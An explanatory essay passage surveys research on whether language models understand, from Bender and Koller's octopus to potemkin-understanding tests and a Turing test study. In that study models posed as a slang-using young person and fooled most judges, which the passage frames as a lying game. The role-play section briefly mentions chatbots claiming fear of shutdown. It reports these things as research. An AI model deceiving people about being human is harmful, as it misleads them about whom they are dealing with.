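E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A system trained only on text receives the expressions but not the intents.

Bender and Koller give the example of a very clever octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has no idea what the words refer to. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", since B often said so in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some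 sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails, because a useful answer depends on what sticks and bears are like.

A believed the earlier replies because people who write English normally mean something by it. In Bender and Koller's account, A alone gave the octopus's messages their meaning. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

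Bender took the idea further in 2021 with Timnit Gebru and other colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) Much of the paper is about the energy large models use and the prejudices in their training text. The parrot comparison is part of a warning that readers will mistake fluent text for somebody's considered opinion.

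The prediction about the bear now looks doubtful, since a current chatbot can easily suggest what to do with the sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that chatbots learn from a web full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's chat. But they also argued that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This argument assumes that a system without access to meaning can only look up stored replies, as Block's machine does. A system that generalises can produce replies it hasn't stored, so we have to find out by experiment how far it can get from text alone.

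Their argument, as they acknowledge, applies only to systems that train on form alone. They give the example of a model that trains on all the Java code on the website GitHub and then has to run a program. They say it would be unfair to expect this because the model has never had access to what programs do. They concede that some of that code contains tests with inputs and expected outputs, which could give a suitable learner part of what it lacks. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for code that passed such tests, and many chatbots also train on pictures and human ratings. The strict argument therefore no longer covers most chatbots, but this doesn't prove that those chatbots understand.

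### Can words get their meaning from other words?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts. Nobody can point to an alibi, for example, but someone understands the word if they know how it connects with crimes, suspects, times and places, and all of these connections leave traces in text.

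Stevan Harnad, whom Bender and Koller cite, made the classic objection that a person who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words. But a dictionary contains a tiny part of what people write, and a large body of text may narrow down what the words are about much further.

An experiment with the board game Othello supports this in a small, artificial world. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, without the rules or a board, yet the moves it predicted were nearly always legal. The researchers could read from the network's activity which squares were occupied and by which player. When they changed this activity so that a piece switched sides, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, because the network had built, from form alone, something that worked as a board.

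Othello is an easy case, because the list of moves determines the board, while text describes the world with gaps and mistakes. Even in a closed world, a model can predict well with an inaccurate map of that world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' routes were almost always valid, but the street map they implied contained streets that don't exist, and the models did much worse when a few closed roads forced a detour.

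### Whose beliefs and whose intentions?

Even a model that represents the world well may not mean anything by what it writes. In response to this problem, Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that because text comes from people who believe and want things, a system can predict it better by inferring what kind of person is writing. He cited a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Setting that unit by hand made the network write praise or complaints.

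This contradicts Bender and Koller, who call it hopeless to reconstruct intents from form alone. A reviewer's opinion is a very simple intent, though, and Andreas claims only that models represent authors approximately. His account also explains why a model can write consistently from a point of view that contradicts the rest of its training text. But a model can represent an author's beliefs without holding them, just as a novelist can keep track of a murderer's plans without wanting anyone dead.

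Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the comparison with fiction in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and that a conversation usually leaves many versions of that character possible. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the user asks the model to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person would normally have chosen the object at the start.

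Role play is a useful way to talk about a chatbot that says it is lonely or afraid of being switched off, because ordinary words such as "says" and "afraid" then apply to the character. It is less useful for describing ability. An actor can play a great mathematician without knowing any mathematics because the script supplies the lines, but GPT-6 Astra had no script when it solved research problems whose solutions weren't in print. Shanahan and his colleagues don't suggest that role play is harmless, since a character that acts through real tools has real effects. How a model plays the guessing game also depends partly on design, since a reasoning model could write down an object before the first question if the software kept that note for later turns.

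Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to look for an agent in large AI models. Gopnik had earlier compared the models to libraries, and *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. For example, the price of wheat reflects the knowledge of thousands of farmers and bakers, but people don't treat the price as something that could understand wheat.

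Block similarly imagined a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. He seems brilliant, but he is only repeating their moves. It is harder to say that a model is only repeating others when it solves a problem nobody has solved before. Farrell and his colleagues could answer that markets also produce prices that no single person worked out, so new results don't refute their view. But comparing models to markets doesn't tell us what a model will be able to do next. To predict that, we still need to know how it generalises.

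### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the mistake when asked. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) take this combination as a sign that the model doesn't understand the concept the way people do. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

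Their argument is about what exams can prove. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because people's mistakes follow such patterns, a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person has understood. Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into right and wrong, with f* as the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if no person could answer all of it correctly with a mistaken interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if:

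f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A language model can correctly answer questions that would show that a person understands a concept, but still have the concept wrong. When this happens, exams written for people are not valid evidence of the model's understanding.

The team used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then asked to recognise examples, write their own and edit others. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample, then judged in a new conversation whether it fit the concept. The team doubled the published rates for recognition and self-judgement so that guessing scores 1. The table converts them back to percentages.

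| Model | Wrong when recognising examples (%) | Wrong when writing (%) | Wrong when editing (%) | Contradicted its own example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

These models could define more concepts than they could apply. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to conflicting ideas of the same concept within one model. That explanation fits GPT-4o but hardly fits DeepSeek-R1, which almost never contradicted itself and still got half of the editing tasks wrong.

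The main comparison includes no people, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The team judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is convincing for rhymes, but less so for psychological biases, which the models had to identify in posts from a Reddit forum, in agreement with experts. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy but miss it in a story about a bad relationship. People who know that Noah built the ark also miss the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

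These models are all old, but newer ones showed a similar gap. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which require a solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each rule, they added five tasks in which the model had to write the rule as a program, judge five examples, produce a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the original puzzles. These models and two others got all five extra tasks right for only 21–58% of the puzzles, and for 1–8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

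Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passes each task 85% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only about 44% of the time (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). By the same calculation, passing all five 1–8% of the time corresponds to passing each task about 40–60% of the time. Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline. They also ran most models at low reasoning settings. They checked only that someone on their own team could solve each new puzzle, so it is unknown how many people would pass all five tasks. Their more telling result is that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

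Language models also judge mathematical solutions less well than they produce them. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models which can solve problems often overlook missing or shuffled steps in someone else's solution when its answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of language models.

### Five minutes with a judge

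In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with nearly 300 people. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen told some models to act as a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Judges who took it for the person (%) |
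|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the character | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the character | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without it | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36 |
| ELIZA | 23 |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21 |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Sixty years earlier, many people would have accepted such imitation as proof of thought. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar standard of fooling 30% of judges in five minutes was only Turing's prediction for about the year 2000. His criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often as they would be in a party game where a man pretends to be a woman.

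The table shows that the test measures something other than understanding. GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on whether it was given a description of a character, which added nothing to what it could work out. GPT-4o can write programs and explain tax law, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which can only rearrange sentences. GPT-4.5 also beat real humans, though it cannot be more human than they are. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as saying that, for the models, the test is "a game about lying". Judges looked for signs of a person, such as slang and a lack of eagerness, which a model can imitate.

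The result rules out one old argument, that a machine which learned from text would give itself away in ordinary conversation. It doesn't show how the model would do in a longer test or with a different audience. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finland, but treats how it passed and what the judges relied on as more important than the pass itself. *Who are you?* describes a much larger online game with two-minute chats, in which players recognised a bot 60% of the time. Block foresaw that a few stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might be enough to pass a short test, because people get bored, misread things and change the subject.

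### Process, intent and degrees

People who judge understanding by behaviour and people who judge it by process disagree less about real models than it seems. A model that has stored a pattern instead of the order of operations will eventually get a calculation like 7 − 4 × 7 wrong. Those who care only about behaviour can look inside the network to predict such errors, and those who care about process can use the errors as evidence about it. The two groups disagree only about a system that would never fail. Block thought such a system might still understand nothing, and no test of its answers could disprove this.

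Disagreements about intent often confuse recovering what a speaker intends with intending to say something oneself. Bender and Koller define understanding as the first, which a listener can do without the second. When GPT-5 learned in the tangram game which figure a description referred to, it did part of what they call understanding. Whether it meant anything by its own descriptions is a separate question. Those who hold that conversation needs two partners with purposes of their own can accept that GPT-5 partly understood in this sense and still deny that it meant anything. More accurate answers won't settle this, but it would matter whether a model keeps to a purpose that nobody restates, across situations in which imitating a typical reply would lead it away from that purpose.

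The third dispute is whether understanding comes in degrees. In Mancoridis and colleagues' framework, one wrong example is enough to show that a model has the concept wrong. Most people explain even a zip badly, so few would pass this test. Bender and Koller are more flexible than you would guess from their octopus example, since they accept that a learner can pick up more facets of meaning as it gets more than text to learn from. People also understand words to different degrees. Someone blind from birth can know that red is closer to orange than to blue, that it signals danger and that blood is red, but can't pick out a red apple by sight. If understanding has parts like these, a model can have some and lack others, so there is no single answer to whether it understands even one word.
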